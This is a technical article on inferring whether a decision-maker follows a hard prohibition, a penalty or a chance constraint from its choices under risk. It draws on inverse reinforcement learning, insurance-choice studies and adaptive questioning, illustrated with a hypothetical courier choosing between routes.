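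### When every route carries some risk

Suppose the detour now has a 0.1% chance of harm, so that no route is perfectly safe. D's rule then forbids both routes, and D will stay at the depot if it can do so without endangering anyone. The observer should therefore record refusals to travel as well as choices between routes. If D has to go out, the original rule gives it no instruction, and there are at least two natural replacements.

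One rule is to minimize the chance of harm first and consider reward only to break ties. It follows from Liu and colleagues' definition of a hard constraint, which sets the limit at the lowest possible cost. Suppose the shortcut has a 0.2% risk of harm and the other route has a 0.1% risk. A and B would accept the extra risk for a gain of more than 0.1 units, and C would accept it for any gain. A courier following this rule would refuse the extra risk whatever the reward. It would also give up 50 units for a third route that lowered the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, while A would give up at most 0.05 units for that reduction.

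The other replacement is to ignore risks below some small level, such as 0.1%. This turns the prohibition into a chance constraint with a very low limit. The courier then takes the best-paid route within that limit. Unlike the courier that minimizes harm, it won't accept lower pay to reduce the risk further.

A ban on the shortcut itself avoids the problem because it forbids the act regardless of the chance of harm. The courier can still take the detour, but the ban no longer keeps the courier from causing harm, because the detour is dangerous too.

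### Experiments that change the payoffs

In their last set of experiments, with 4,045 participants, Gächter and colleagues added consequences to the traffic-light task. One group played the original version. For a second group, breaking the rule canceled a \$1 donation to the Red Cross. For two more groups, breaking the rule canceled the donation and also carried a chance of losing all their earnings from the task. That chance was 10% for one group and 90% for the other.

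| Consequence of breaking the rule | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Charity loses \$1 | 61% |
| Charity loses \$1, 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| Charity loses \$1, 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

Waiting costs about half of a participant's earnings, so a 10% chance of losing everything is too low to make waiting worthwhile, and a 90% chance is more than enough. The results fit this calculation for some participants, since the 10% chance barely changed compliance and the 90% chance raised it by 16 percentage points. But most of those who complied at 90% would probably have complied without any penalty, and 22% of the participants facing that risk still broke the rule. Each group contained different people, so the experiment measures how the share of rule-followers changes but not any one person's threshold.

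Researchers can easily test the same software agent at many payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Language models acting as the second player faced nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each. The results show how often each model accepts each offer, much like the courier's threshold curve.

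The researchers also ran a version with different payoffs, in which a model gained by rejecting an offer only if the offer was below its outside option. This let them check whether a model was responding to the payoffs or copying what it had read about the ultimatum game, where people often reject low offers. The same check would be useful for a language model playing the courier, which might refuse the shortcut because stories about dangerous shortcuts usually end badly. However, the benchmark includes no stated rule, so its results can't show whether a model is obeying a prohibition or weighing harm against reward.

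Multiplying every payoff by the same factor, such as doubling both $g$ and the loss from a harm, doesn't change which route A, B, C or D chooses. For A and B, this is because only the ratio of $g$ to the loss matters. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the overall scale in this way and found that the combination of model and prompt language accounted for 17% of the variation across conditions, more than the payoff scale did on its own. An observer of LLM agents should therefore repeat the courier's trips in different wordings and languages before attributing a refusal to the stakes.

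### Recovering a risk attitude over longer tasks

The threshold curve treats each trip separately. Lazzati and Metelli study tasks with several steps, where the demonstrator maximizes the expected value of $U(G)$, $G$ is the total reward, and $U$ is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function. The observer knows the rewards and tries to learn $U$. Lazzati and Metelli fix the scale of $U$ by setting $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, where $H$ is the highest possible total reward.

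If every action's result is certain, an observer cannot learn anything about $U$ from the demonstrations. Each plan then leads to one known total, and every increasing utility function ranks those totals in the same order, so a cautious demonstrator and a reckless one both choose the plan with the largest total. To learn about risk attitudes, the observer needs demonstrations in which some results are uncertain.

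Even then, one environment may reveal little. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the demonstrator can choose between two gambles:

| Total reward | Chance under the chosen gamble | Chance under the other gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% |

With $U(2)=2$, the choice implies only that

$$U(1.5)\le \tfrac{2}{3}\,\big(1+U(1)\big).$$

This is one inequality in two unknowns. It rules out risk neutrality, since the rejected gamble has the higher average (1.4 against 1.35), and it also rules out every utility function that flattens out as the total grows. But $U(1)$ could still be anything between 0 and 2.

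The remaining utility functions can predict different choices when the odds change. In another example, the demonstrator prefers a gamble that gives 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability to one that gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Two utility functions explain this choice and differ only in the value they assign to a total of 0.75, which is 0.02 for the first and 0.99 for the second. If the rejected gamble is replaced with a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0, the demonstrator would switch to the new gamble under the first function but keep the original choice under the second. The ambiguity also affects imitation in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which a policy is almost optimal under one compatible utility function but falls short of optimal by at least 1 under another.

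Observing behavior in more environments can remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the observer knows all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards, only one utility function fits. The theorem requires at least three states, two actions and two steps.

The proof uses the standard gamble, an old method for measuring utility. The observer offers a certain total against a gamble between a higher and a lower one, and adjusts the odds until the demonstrator finds both equally good. Suppose totals range from 0 to 2 and the demonstrator's utility is $\sqrt{2G}$. The observer would find these points of indifference:

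| Certain total | Gamble | Chance of the higher total at indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 or 1 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.5 or 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 71% |

A risk-neutral demonstrator would be indifferent at 50% in every row. Each row gives an equation, such as $U(1.5)=0.54\times 2+0.46\,U(1)$, and the three equations determine $U(0.5)$, $U(1)$ and $U(1.5)$. One more gamble is then enough to find the utility of any other total.

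No one can observe every environment, so the theorem describes what is possible in principle. It also assumes that some utility function describes the demonstrator, which isn't true of C. Under expected utility, the chance of harm at which the courier turns back would depend on $g$, but C always turns back at 1%. An observer who ran the gambles on C would see choices that no single $U$ could explain, which would be useful evidence.

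Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a five-step game with money as the reward. The game has four levels. At each step, a player can stay put and earn a fixed payment, earn nothing and have a one-in-three chance of moving up, or earn double the payment and have a one-in-five chance of dropping down. The participants knew all the odds and payments. They said what they would do at various levels and steps, with different amounts already earned.

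For 10 of the 15 participants, the amount already earned affected the choice. A penalized-reward agent like A would ignore it. Some of these differences may be slips, since a single inconsistent answer can look like an effect of past earnings. The participants were also describing their choices rather than playing for money. Still, if the courier's earlier earnings differ between trips, a change in its threshold may come from those earnings rather than from the new chance of harm.

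A further test used the same answers to compare several utility functions. For each function, it calculated the loss, meaning the share of the best achievable utility that a participant's answers would have given up if that function were their true utility. The average loss was 28% for a risk-neutral function, 13% for a risk-averse square-root function, and 22% for functions fitted to each participant's own answers to eight standard gambles. Risk attitudes measured with one-off gambles thus carried over imperfectly to a five-step game. For two participants, every function tested gave a loss of 1% or less, so their answers did not show whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

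### Curved utility or distorted probabilities

Insurance is a natural version of the courier's problem, because customers pay a fixed premium to avoid an uncertain loss. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim it pays itself, for each of three kinds of coverage. The researchers knew every deductible on offer and its price, and they estimated each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records for each type of policy. These chances averaged about 7% for car collisions, 2% for other car damage and 8% for the home.

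A household may pay a lot for a low deductible because its utility is curved, so that each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before, or because it acts as though a claim were more likely than it is. The model allows for both. The coefficient $r$ measures the curvature, and the function $\Omega(p)$ gives the probability the household acts on when the true probability is $p$.

One choice between two deductibles cannot show whether a household has curved utility or acts as though a claim were more likely than it is. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay at most \$50 to lower its deductible from \$1,000 to \$500. Its utility may have no curvature and it may act as though the chance were 10%, since 10% of \$500 is \$50, or it may use the correct 5% and have a curvature of 0.00222. Adding a third deductible separates the two explanations. To go from \$500 to \$250,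 the household that doubles the probability would pay \$25, but the household with curved utility would pay only \$18.61, because curvature matters less for smaller losses.

Barseghyan and colleagues found large distortions:

| Estimated chance of a claim | Chance the households acted on |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 15.6% |

Barseghyan and colleagues estimated a utility curvature of 0.0129 when they assumed that households used the correct claim probabilities, but only 0.00064, about a twentieth of that, when they allowed for distorted probabilities. An analyst who assumed correct probabilities would have attributed all of the households' caution to curved utility. The researchers found that distorted probabilities generally had a larger effect than curvature on what a household would pay for a lower deductible, although the two mattered about equally at the highest claim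 probabilities in the data.

These households don't behave like B either. CVaR multiplies small probabilities by a constant, $1/\alpha$, but the households acted roughly as though they had added six percentage points. To match the three estimates, the worst share, $\alpha$, would have to be 24%, 45% and 64% respectively. Barseghyan and colleagues rejected a form of loss aversion and a form of disappointment aversion as explanations for a similar reason. Both imply a distortion that disappears as the risk approaches zero, but the estimated distortion does not.

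This pattern could mislead someone testing for a prohibition. A courier that added six percentage points to every risk would demand a substantial reward even at $p=0.005$, and would refuse a small offer just as D does. Only a larger offer at the same $p$ would tell the two apart. This comparison is an extrapolation, though, because the study has little data on risks below 1%.

The estimates describe typical behavior rather than exact rules. In simulations with the fitted model, random variation changed the chosen deductible about half the time. The study also can't show whether households overestimated the odds or knew them and gave losses extra weight.

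### How the test can fail

Sometimes the stakes are too low to tell couriers apart. Of the four couriers, only D refuses all three trips proposed earlier, but a courier outside this group could refuse them for other reasons. The largest ratio of reward to risk among these trips is $8/0.05=160$, so any courier with a penalty of 160 or more per harm would turn them all down, as would one that limits the chance of harm to 0.1%. Offering 8 units at $p=0.005$ would raise the minimum penalty that explains a refusal to 1,600, and lowering $p$ further would test for smaller limits on the chance of harm. The rule-following experiments have the same weakness. When someone gives up \$1.20 to obey a rule, the observer learns only that obeying it is worth more than \$1.20 to them.

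The chance of harm $p$ and the reward $g$ can also easily change together by accident, since dangerous work often pays more. Suppose the courier refuses 1 unit of reward at a 2% chance of harm, 2 units at 4% and 4 units at 8%. All four couriers would refuse all three offers. The reward is always 50 times the chance of harm, so for a penalized courier the refusals show only that the penalty is at least 50.

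A switch can be just as ambiguous. If a courier refuses 1 unit at 5% and then accepts 8 units at 0.5%, it may have responded to the higher reward or to the lower risk. The switch rules out D, but A, B and C would all behave this way. The observer needs at least one trip on which only the reward or only the risk changed.

Barseghyan and colleagues faced this problem because the insurer set the prices. They needed prices to vary among households with the same risk, and risk to vary for reasons unrelated to the households' preferences. For collision coverage, the household characteristics they allowed to influence preferences explained only 16% of the variation in prices and 34% of the variation in claim probabilities. Much of the rest came from features such as the insurer's territory codes, which are arguably unrelated to how a household feels about risk.

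Finally, the demonstrator may be wrong about $p$. If C believes a 0.5% risk is 2%, it refuses the shortcut and looks like D. If D believes the same risk is zero, it accepts the shortcut and looks like C. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues note in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that even under standard expected utility theory, people's attitudes to risk can differ because of the curvature of their utility or because of their beliefs.

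Some methods do not assume that beliefs are accurate. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate risk preferences from perceived risk using only people's choices from menus of insurance plans, without claims data. For the courier, it is simpler to ask the demonstrator to estimate the chance of harm before each trip, and to plot the threshold against both that estimate and the true value.

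Demonstrators can misunderstand the stakes too. In the traffic-light task, 70% of participants followed the rule when Gächter and colleagues did not first ask them about the payoffs, compared with 57.8% when they did. Some participants may therefore have followed the rule only because they hadn't realized what it cost them. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in a prisoner's dilemma where language models were supposed to keep their penalties low. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the units and maximized its penalties.

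To catch errors like this before the risky trips, the observer can offer two equally safe detours, one of which pays more. All four couriers would take the better-paid one, and so would a courier with a ban on the shortcut. If the demonstrator doesn't, it has probably misunderstood the payoffs, and its later refusals are weak evidence of caution.

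## Comparing demonstrations from several environments

Often the observer cannot set the stakes or the chance of harm and has only existing records. For example, a delivery company may have logs of one courier's trips in several districts. Suppose the courier took the same route on every trip within a district, and the company knows $g$ and $p$ for each district.

| District | Extra reward | Chance of harm | Route | Implied penalty per harm | Implied limit on the chance of harm |
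|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 5% | Detour | at least 20 | below 5% |
| East | 2 | 4% | Detour | at least 50 | below 4% |
| South | 0.3 | 0.2% | Shortcut | below 150 | at least 0.2% |
| West | 6 | 3% | Detour | at least 200 | below 3% |

All four types of courier fit the North log. The South log rules out a hard prohibition. South and West together rule out a fixed penalty, because the penalty would have to be both below 150 and at least 200. They also rule out a CVaR agent, because its threshold grows at most in proportion to the chance of harm. That chance is 15 times as high in West, so a threshold below 0.3 in South implies one below 4.5 in West. Only a chance constraint remains, with a limit between 0.2% and 3%.

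The logs from East raised the minimum penalty consistent with the courier's behavior but ruled out none of the explanations. A new district can separate two explanations only if they predict different routes there, so its rewards or dynamics must differ enough to push at least one type of courier past the threshold where it changes route. The explanation, including the size of any penalty, must also stay the same across districts. A courier with a penalty of 100 in the first three districts and 250 in West would have produced exactly the same logs.

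### Recovering a shared reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when two environments determine a single reward. Their demonstrator has an entropy bonus with weight $\eta$, and the observer knows its exact choice probabilities. In one environment, the state bonuses that Kang describes leave the reward ambiguous. The observer can assign any value $v(s)$ to each state, and this reward will explain the behavior:

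$$r(s,a)=\eta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ remain free.

The ambiguity arises because each choice reflects both an immediate reward and the value of where the action leads. Suppose a trip can end at the market or the square. The main road always leads to the square, while a side street leads to the market half the time. With an entropy weight of 1, a courier that takes the side street on 88% of trips values it 2 units more than the main road, but the observer can't tell whether it likes the street or the market. In another town, the side street leads to the market only 10% of the time, and the courier takes it on 77% of trips, which implies an advantage of 1.2 units. Lowering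 the chance of reaching the market by 0.4 therefore reduced the advantage by 0.8, so ending at the market is worth 2 units more than ending at the square, and the side street itself is worth 1 unit more than the main road.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a check that a computer can run. The formula above must give the same reward in both environments, which yields one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each of the $n$ states. If the matrix of these equations has rank $2n-1$, the reward is unique up to an added constant, which never affects behavior. If the rank is lower, several rewards fit. On a grid of 100 cells, two experts whose moves were random 20% and 40% of the time were enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Changing only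 the discount factor can also be enough.

The check needs accurate transition probabilities, because small errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated probabilities, which requires a margin that grows with the estimation error.

Some differences between environments are never enough to identify the reward. For example, the state might include weather that depends only on past weather, not on the demonstrator's actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts can determine the reward, even if weather patterns differ between environments.

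Even if the reward remains ambiguous, the observer may be able to predict behavior in a new environment. If demonstrations from a third environment would not narrow down the reward further, every reward that fits the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third. The observer can check this condition from the transition probabilities alone. In a simulated grid with wind, demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, but the recovered reward still produced the right policy under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investments, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 required for a unique reward, yet the recovered reward predicted the firm's behavior when productivity was much more volatile. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities made it unique.

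### Why a unique reward can still be wrong

Both papers assume that the demonstrator maximizes a reward and gives every action a nonzero probability. Agent D never takes a dangerous shortcut, so the formula would require the logarithm of zero. An agent with a policy-wide limit can give every action a nonzero probability, but its multiplier changes with the environment, so the penalized rewards that reproduce its behavior change too.

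Suppose a noisy courier with an entropy weight of 1 may cause harm on at most 1% of trips on average in each district, and the shortcut always earns 1 unit more than the detour. The courier takes the shortcut on 20% of trips in a district where the chance of harm is 5%, and on 10% of trips in a district where it is 10%. An observer who doesn't know the reward and assumes that the courier has no limit would find only one combination of shortcut reward and harm penalty that fits both districts. The shortcut would earn 0.58 less than the detour, and each harm would carry a penalty of 16.2. In fact, the shortcut earns 1 more and harm carries no penalty.

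The mistake shows up in a third district, where the chance of harm is 2%. The inferred reward predicts that the courier will take the shortcut on 29% of trips there, but the courier takes it on 50%. An observer who already knew that the shortcut earned 1 unit would have needed only the first two districts, because they imply different penalties, 47.7 and 32.0. The rank condition shows only whether a shared reward would be unique if one existed. To check whether one exists, the observer should fit a reward to some environments and test it on another.

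### Transferring a learned correction or a learned cost

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare what happens when an observer learns a penalty or a constraint in one environment and uses it in another. Both methods start from a known reward. Inverse reward correction (IRC) adds a term $\Delta r$ to that reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Hugessen and colleagues tested this simplification. ICRL leaves the reward unchanged and learns a cost for a constraint.

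Yue and colleagues describe all feasible corrections rather than picking one. A correction is feasible if the expert's actions are at least as good as all others under the corrected reward. If a courier declines a shortcut worth 1 extra unit of reward, for example, any correction of $-1$ or lower on the shortcut is feasible.

A feasible cost has to meet different conditions. All the actions the expert takes in a state must have the same expected total cost. An action the expert doesn't take must cost more than these if it would have earned more reward, since otherwise the expert could have done better. If it would have earned no more reward, it must not cost more. The courier's shortcut must therefore cost more than the detour, but a slow alley that earns less reward than the detour must not.

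Learning is harder in ICRL because it has to estimate which untaken actions would have earned more. The bound on the number of samples grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for IRC and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for ICRL. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference in how much data the methods need may not match this factor. The ICRL bound also gets worse when the reward of some untaken action differs only slightly from that of the expert's action.

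The simpler method can fail when the rewards change, just as the penalty of 1.5 did in Liu and colleagues' example. In Yue and colleagues' version, an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe one earns 1, and IRC can explain the expert's choice of the safe path with a correction of $-1.1$. In a new environment where the paths earn 2.1 and 0.9, a copy with that correction takes the unsafe path, which a hard constraint would still exclude. A correction of $-3$ would have kept the copy on the safe path, but nothing in the original demonstrations favors it over $-1.1$.

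The safety guarantee for ICRL is also limited to hard constraints, and it covers only forbidden actions that earn more reward than the expert's in both the old and new environments. Suppose the slow alley is also dangerous. In the first district it earns less reward than the detour, so the courier has no reason to use it and the learned cost must not penalize it. If the alley becomes the fastest route in another district, the learned cost will not stop the copy from using it.

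The guarantee does not hold for soft constraints. According to Yue and colleagues' poster for the paper, a learned cost can then fail when the transition probabilities change, and a correction can fail when either those or the rewards change.

Safe transfer is easy if the copy may do only what the expert did, so Yue and colleagues also bound how much reward the copy could lose. The bound assumes that both environments have the same true constraint and that a policy with an entropy bonus visits every permitted state often enough. It gets tighter as the environments' transition probabilities become more similar and the error in the learned cost shrinks.

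IRC and ICRL were tested on four small grids. In the original environments, 5% of moves were random and the goal was worth 1. In the new ones, 10% of moves were random and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four grids. IRC learned faster in the original environments, but its policies entered forbidden cells in the new ones. The ICRL policies reached zero cost in the new environments, and their rewards approached the expert's.

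These results show that a constraint transfers better than a fixed correction *when the expert has a constraint*. Every expert in the grids learned its policy under a true constraint, and the larger goal rewards could outweigh a fixed correction. The test included no expert that would accept harm for enough reward. ICRL with a hard constraint would turn agent A's detours into a ban, and the copy would then refuse offers that A accepts. Neither method's performance in the grids shows which demonstrator the observer is watching.

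### Different tasks under one rule

The same person may do many tasks under one rule. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Demonstrations of a single task cover few states, and a constraint learner may forbid all the others. In demonstrations of other tasks, the expert passes safely through some of those states.

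In this method, each task has its own known reward and its own simulated learner, but all the learners must obey the same constraint. The algorithm trains the learners under the current constraint, then revises it to penalize behavior that, summed across all the tasks, the learners show and the experts do not. It repeats these steps and keeps the constraint that does best on validation data.

To determine the constraint exactly, the observer would need a distinct expert policy for every combination of state and action, or 400 experts for a grid with 100 cells and four moves. Each expert must also give up reward because of the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result. With enough tasks drawn at random from some population, the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and rewarding as the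 experts', on average over new tasks from that population. The required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

One experiment tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. The ten tasks had different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them afterward did not help either. Learning from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both reward and violations.

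Demonstrations from several tasks can also help distinguish a penalty from a constraint. Kim and colleagues' method gives each task its own multiplier, whereas a penalized-reward agent has the same penalty in every task. An observer could fit both models, and if one fixed penalty explains all the tasks about as well as separate multipliers do, the observer has no reason from the demonstrations to prefer a constraint. The maze experiment was not used to make this comparison, since its experts all had a constraint by design.

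Different people may share a rule but want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tests a method for this case, MOCI, on small grids with grass, rocks and water. One simulated expert likes grass, the other likes rocks, and neither may enter the water. The algorithm receives ten paths from each, shuffled and unlabeled. It estimates which type of expert produced each path and updates its estimate of each type's preferences. It then adds bans as Scobee and Sastry do, but evaluates each one using the paths of the whole group.

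On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If each cell is either banned or free, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25. But little of this improvement came from separating the two types of expert. Over 50 repetitions, the same algorithm had an error of 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 with one, and the results varied between runs by more than this difference. The earlier methods did not learn preferences, which may explain more of the gap.

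MOCI also banned some harmless cells that neither expert had a reason to visit. It both banned water and gave it a negative weight in each expert's reward, so the ban and the weights account for the same avoidance. The paper does not test whether a large enough negative weight would have made the ban unnecessary. The method allows only hard constraints, and the user must choose the number of types in advance.

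### When the learned rule depends on the brakes

A constraint learned from one robot may reflect that robot's abilities as well as the rule it follows, as with the courier that slowed down early because its brakes were weak. At 2 meters per second, a courier that can slow by 1 meter per second each second needs 2 meters to stop. One with brakes four times as strong needs half a meter, so it can safely come much closer to a pedestrian at that speed.

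*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that demonstrations can't separate the rule an expert follows from the dynamics of the system it controls. An expert that must never fail can't enter any state from which failure is unavoidable, so banning those states too doesn't change its best policy. Under ideal conditions, the learning algorithm returns the whole set of these states, not just the failure states.

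The paper's experiments used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction sharply, and the other had about half as much control. The researchers collected roughly 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals and applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. The learned constraints were close to the sets the researchers had computed directly. The less agile car's constraint was visibly larger, although both cars had the same obstacle and the same rule.

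An observer who compares two such constraints could mistake a difference in brakes for a difference in rules. How well a constraint transfers also depends on which robot it comes from and which robot uses it. A constraint from a very agile robot is close to the failure set, so a clumsier robot can use it and plan its own safety margin. A constraint from a clumsy robot makes an agile one too cautious. Even a constraint from a moderately agile robot can be too strict for a clumsier one, which then has to stay clear of the inherited margin as well as the obstacle.

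The paper suggests, as future work, collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. For the two couriers, this would leave the half meter that even the stronger brakes require. The method requires at least one agile demonstrator, and all the demonstrators must follow the same rule.

### Options the demonstrator never considered

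So far, the observer has known which routes were open to the courier. If the shortcut is missing from the courier's map, the courier will take the detour in every district and at every price, just as it would under a ban. Economists call the options a person actually chooses from the choice set. When that set contains only one option, the choice gives no information about preferences, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains.

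Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied how much this matters for 111,890 American households buying car collision insurance. The insurer offered five deductibles, from \$100 to \$1,000. Earlier studies generally assumed that households compared every available deductible, and tended to find surprisingly high risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household considered at least three, and allowed its attitude to risk to affect which ones in any way.

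The popularity of the \$200 deductible suggests that many households did not compare all five options. Raising the deductible from \$100 to \$200 cut a household's premium by as much as raising it from \$200 to \$250. If each step saves \$8, a risk-neutral household prefers \$200 to \$100 only if its chance of a claim is below 8%, and prefers \$200 to \$250 only if that chance is above 16%. So either \$100 or \$250 is always better than \$200, and the same holds at reasonable levels of risk aversion. Yet 15.2% of households chose \$200, more than chose \$100 and \$250 combined. Their choice makes sense if they did not consider the better deductible.

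Under the study's model, at least 76% of households must have considered fewer than five deductibles. Once the researchers allowed for this, much less risk aversion was enough to explain the choices. For a 10% chance of losing \$1,000, the average household might pay as little as \$62 above the expected loss to avoid the risk, whereas an earlier study of Israeli drivers had implied \$267. The average could also be as high as \$307, so the data don't show that households were nearly indifferent to risk. But an observer who assumes that households considered every deductible can mistake the effect of a missing option for risk aversion.

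Data from several environments can help if something changes the payoffs without changing which options people notice. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) gives conditions under which such variation identifies risk aversion. In the simplest case, price must be unrelated to preferences and vary enough to change the choice of every type of person, and what people consider must be unrelated to either price or preferences. The paper relaxes some of these conditions because cautious people may not look at risky options. In its insurance data, risk-neutral households considered each of the safer options 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households did. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) also allows consideration to depend on preferences, and adds that tight budgets can make it unclear which options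 a person had.

Offering a higher reward on the shortcut won't help explain the courier's detours if the route is missing from its map. A log from a night when the street was empty is more useful. If the courier used the street then, it knew the route, and its detours on other nights are evidence about how it responds to danger.

### Comparisons that mislead

A company may have logs from ten districts that look different but are nearly the same in everything that affects the choice. If the chance of harm is always between 4% and 6% and the extra reward between 0.8 and 1.2, all four couriers take the detour everywhere. Even the most informative combination, an extra reward of 1.2 at a 4% chance of harm, shows only that the penalty for harm, if there is one, is at least 30. Before collecting logs from a new district, the observer should calculate what each remaining explanation predicts there.

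Pooling demonstrators with different rules can produce evidence for a rule that none of them has. Suppose agent A takes the shortcut in one district for 0.6 units at a 0.5% chance of harm, and agent D refuses 8 units at a 5% chance in another. If the observer treats them as one courier, that courier's penalty must be both below 120 and at least 160, so no fixed penalty fits. A CVaR agent fails for the same reason as before, and the shortcut trip rules out a prohibition. Only a chance constraint fits the pooled logs, although neither courier has one. The observer should fit each courier separately and pool the logs only if the results are compatible.

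Enforcement can also change with the stakes. A city may set higher fines on the streets where drivers are most tempted, and among the four districts at the start, the shortcut's reward was highest in West. The courier's choices across those districts suggested a limit on the chance of harm, but an ordinary penalized-reward agent would have made the same choices if the penalty for an accident had been 250 in West and 100 in the other districts. Cao and colleagues cite a related warning from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when policy does, so patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another.

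If the logs record the fines, the observer can subtract their expected cost from the known reward and test whether the courier's remaining penalty is constant. If the logs omit the fines, the observer needs two districts with the same enforcement and different stakes. If unrecorded fines always rise with the stakes, more such districts will not help the observer tell a limit from a rising penalty.

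## Choosing which question to ask the demonstrator next

An observer who can offer the courier new trips can choose informative ones instead of waiting for them to appear in the logs. The observer lists the candidate agents, gives each a probability, and works out how each would answer every possible question. The observer then asks the question whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty most, updates the probabilities after the answer, and chooses again.

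The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. Four equally likely couriers give an entropy of 2 bits. A question's expected information is the average amount by which its answer lowers the entropy. For the three trips that separated the couriers earlier, assuming that none of them makes mistakes, it is as follows.

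| Trip | Who takes the shortcut | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0.05$, $g=8$ | A and B | 1 bit |
| $p=0.005$, $g=0.2$ | C | 0.81 bits |
| $p=0.5$, $g=20$ | B | 0.81 bits |

The observer should therefore start with the first trip. If the courier takes the shortcut, it is A or B, and the third trip separates those two. If it takes the detour, it is C or D, and the second trip separates them. This order always identifies the courier in two questions. Starting with either of the other trips takes 2.25 questions on average, because the first answer can identify only one of the four couriers, and the others may take three questions.

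A question with two options can yield at most 1 bit, but a longer menu can yield more. Suppose the observer offers all three shortcuts and the detour at once. Courier A picks the 5% shortcut, which is worth 3 units to it after the penalty. B picks the 50% shortcut, C picks the 0.5% shortcut and D picks the detour, so one answer identifies the courier.

### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose the courier gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The first trip yields only 0.53 bits, because the errors add 0.47 bits of noise. If the courier takes the shortcut, A and B rise to 45% each and C and D fall to 5% each. The third trip is again the best next question, at 0.53 bits, while repeating the first would yield 0.21. The table shows the probabilities if the courier is A and answers correctly each time.

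| After | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shortcut at $p=0.05$, $g=8$ | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Detour at $p=0.5$, $g=20$ | 75% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| The same two answers again | 96% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row assumes that mistakes are independent. A courier that misread the chance of harm the first time will probably misread it again, so the observer should change the numbers slightly or reword the question instead of repeating it exactly.

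Economists use the same loop to measure people's attitudes to risk and delay. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a method that starts with a model of preferences and uses each participant's earlier answers to choose their next question. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

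### Separating one risk attitude from another

The observer can make progress only if the candidates would answer some question differently. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) proves that such a question exists for any two candidates in a broad family. Each candidate has a cost for every outcome and a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs over different worst shares of outcomes. Agent B uses a single CVaR, while another agent might give weight 0.25 to the average of all outcomes and 0.75 to the average of the worst tenth.

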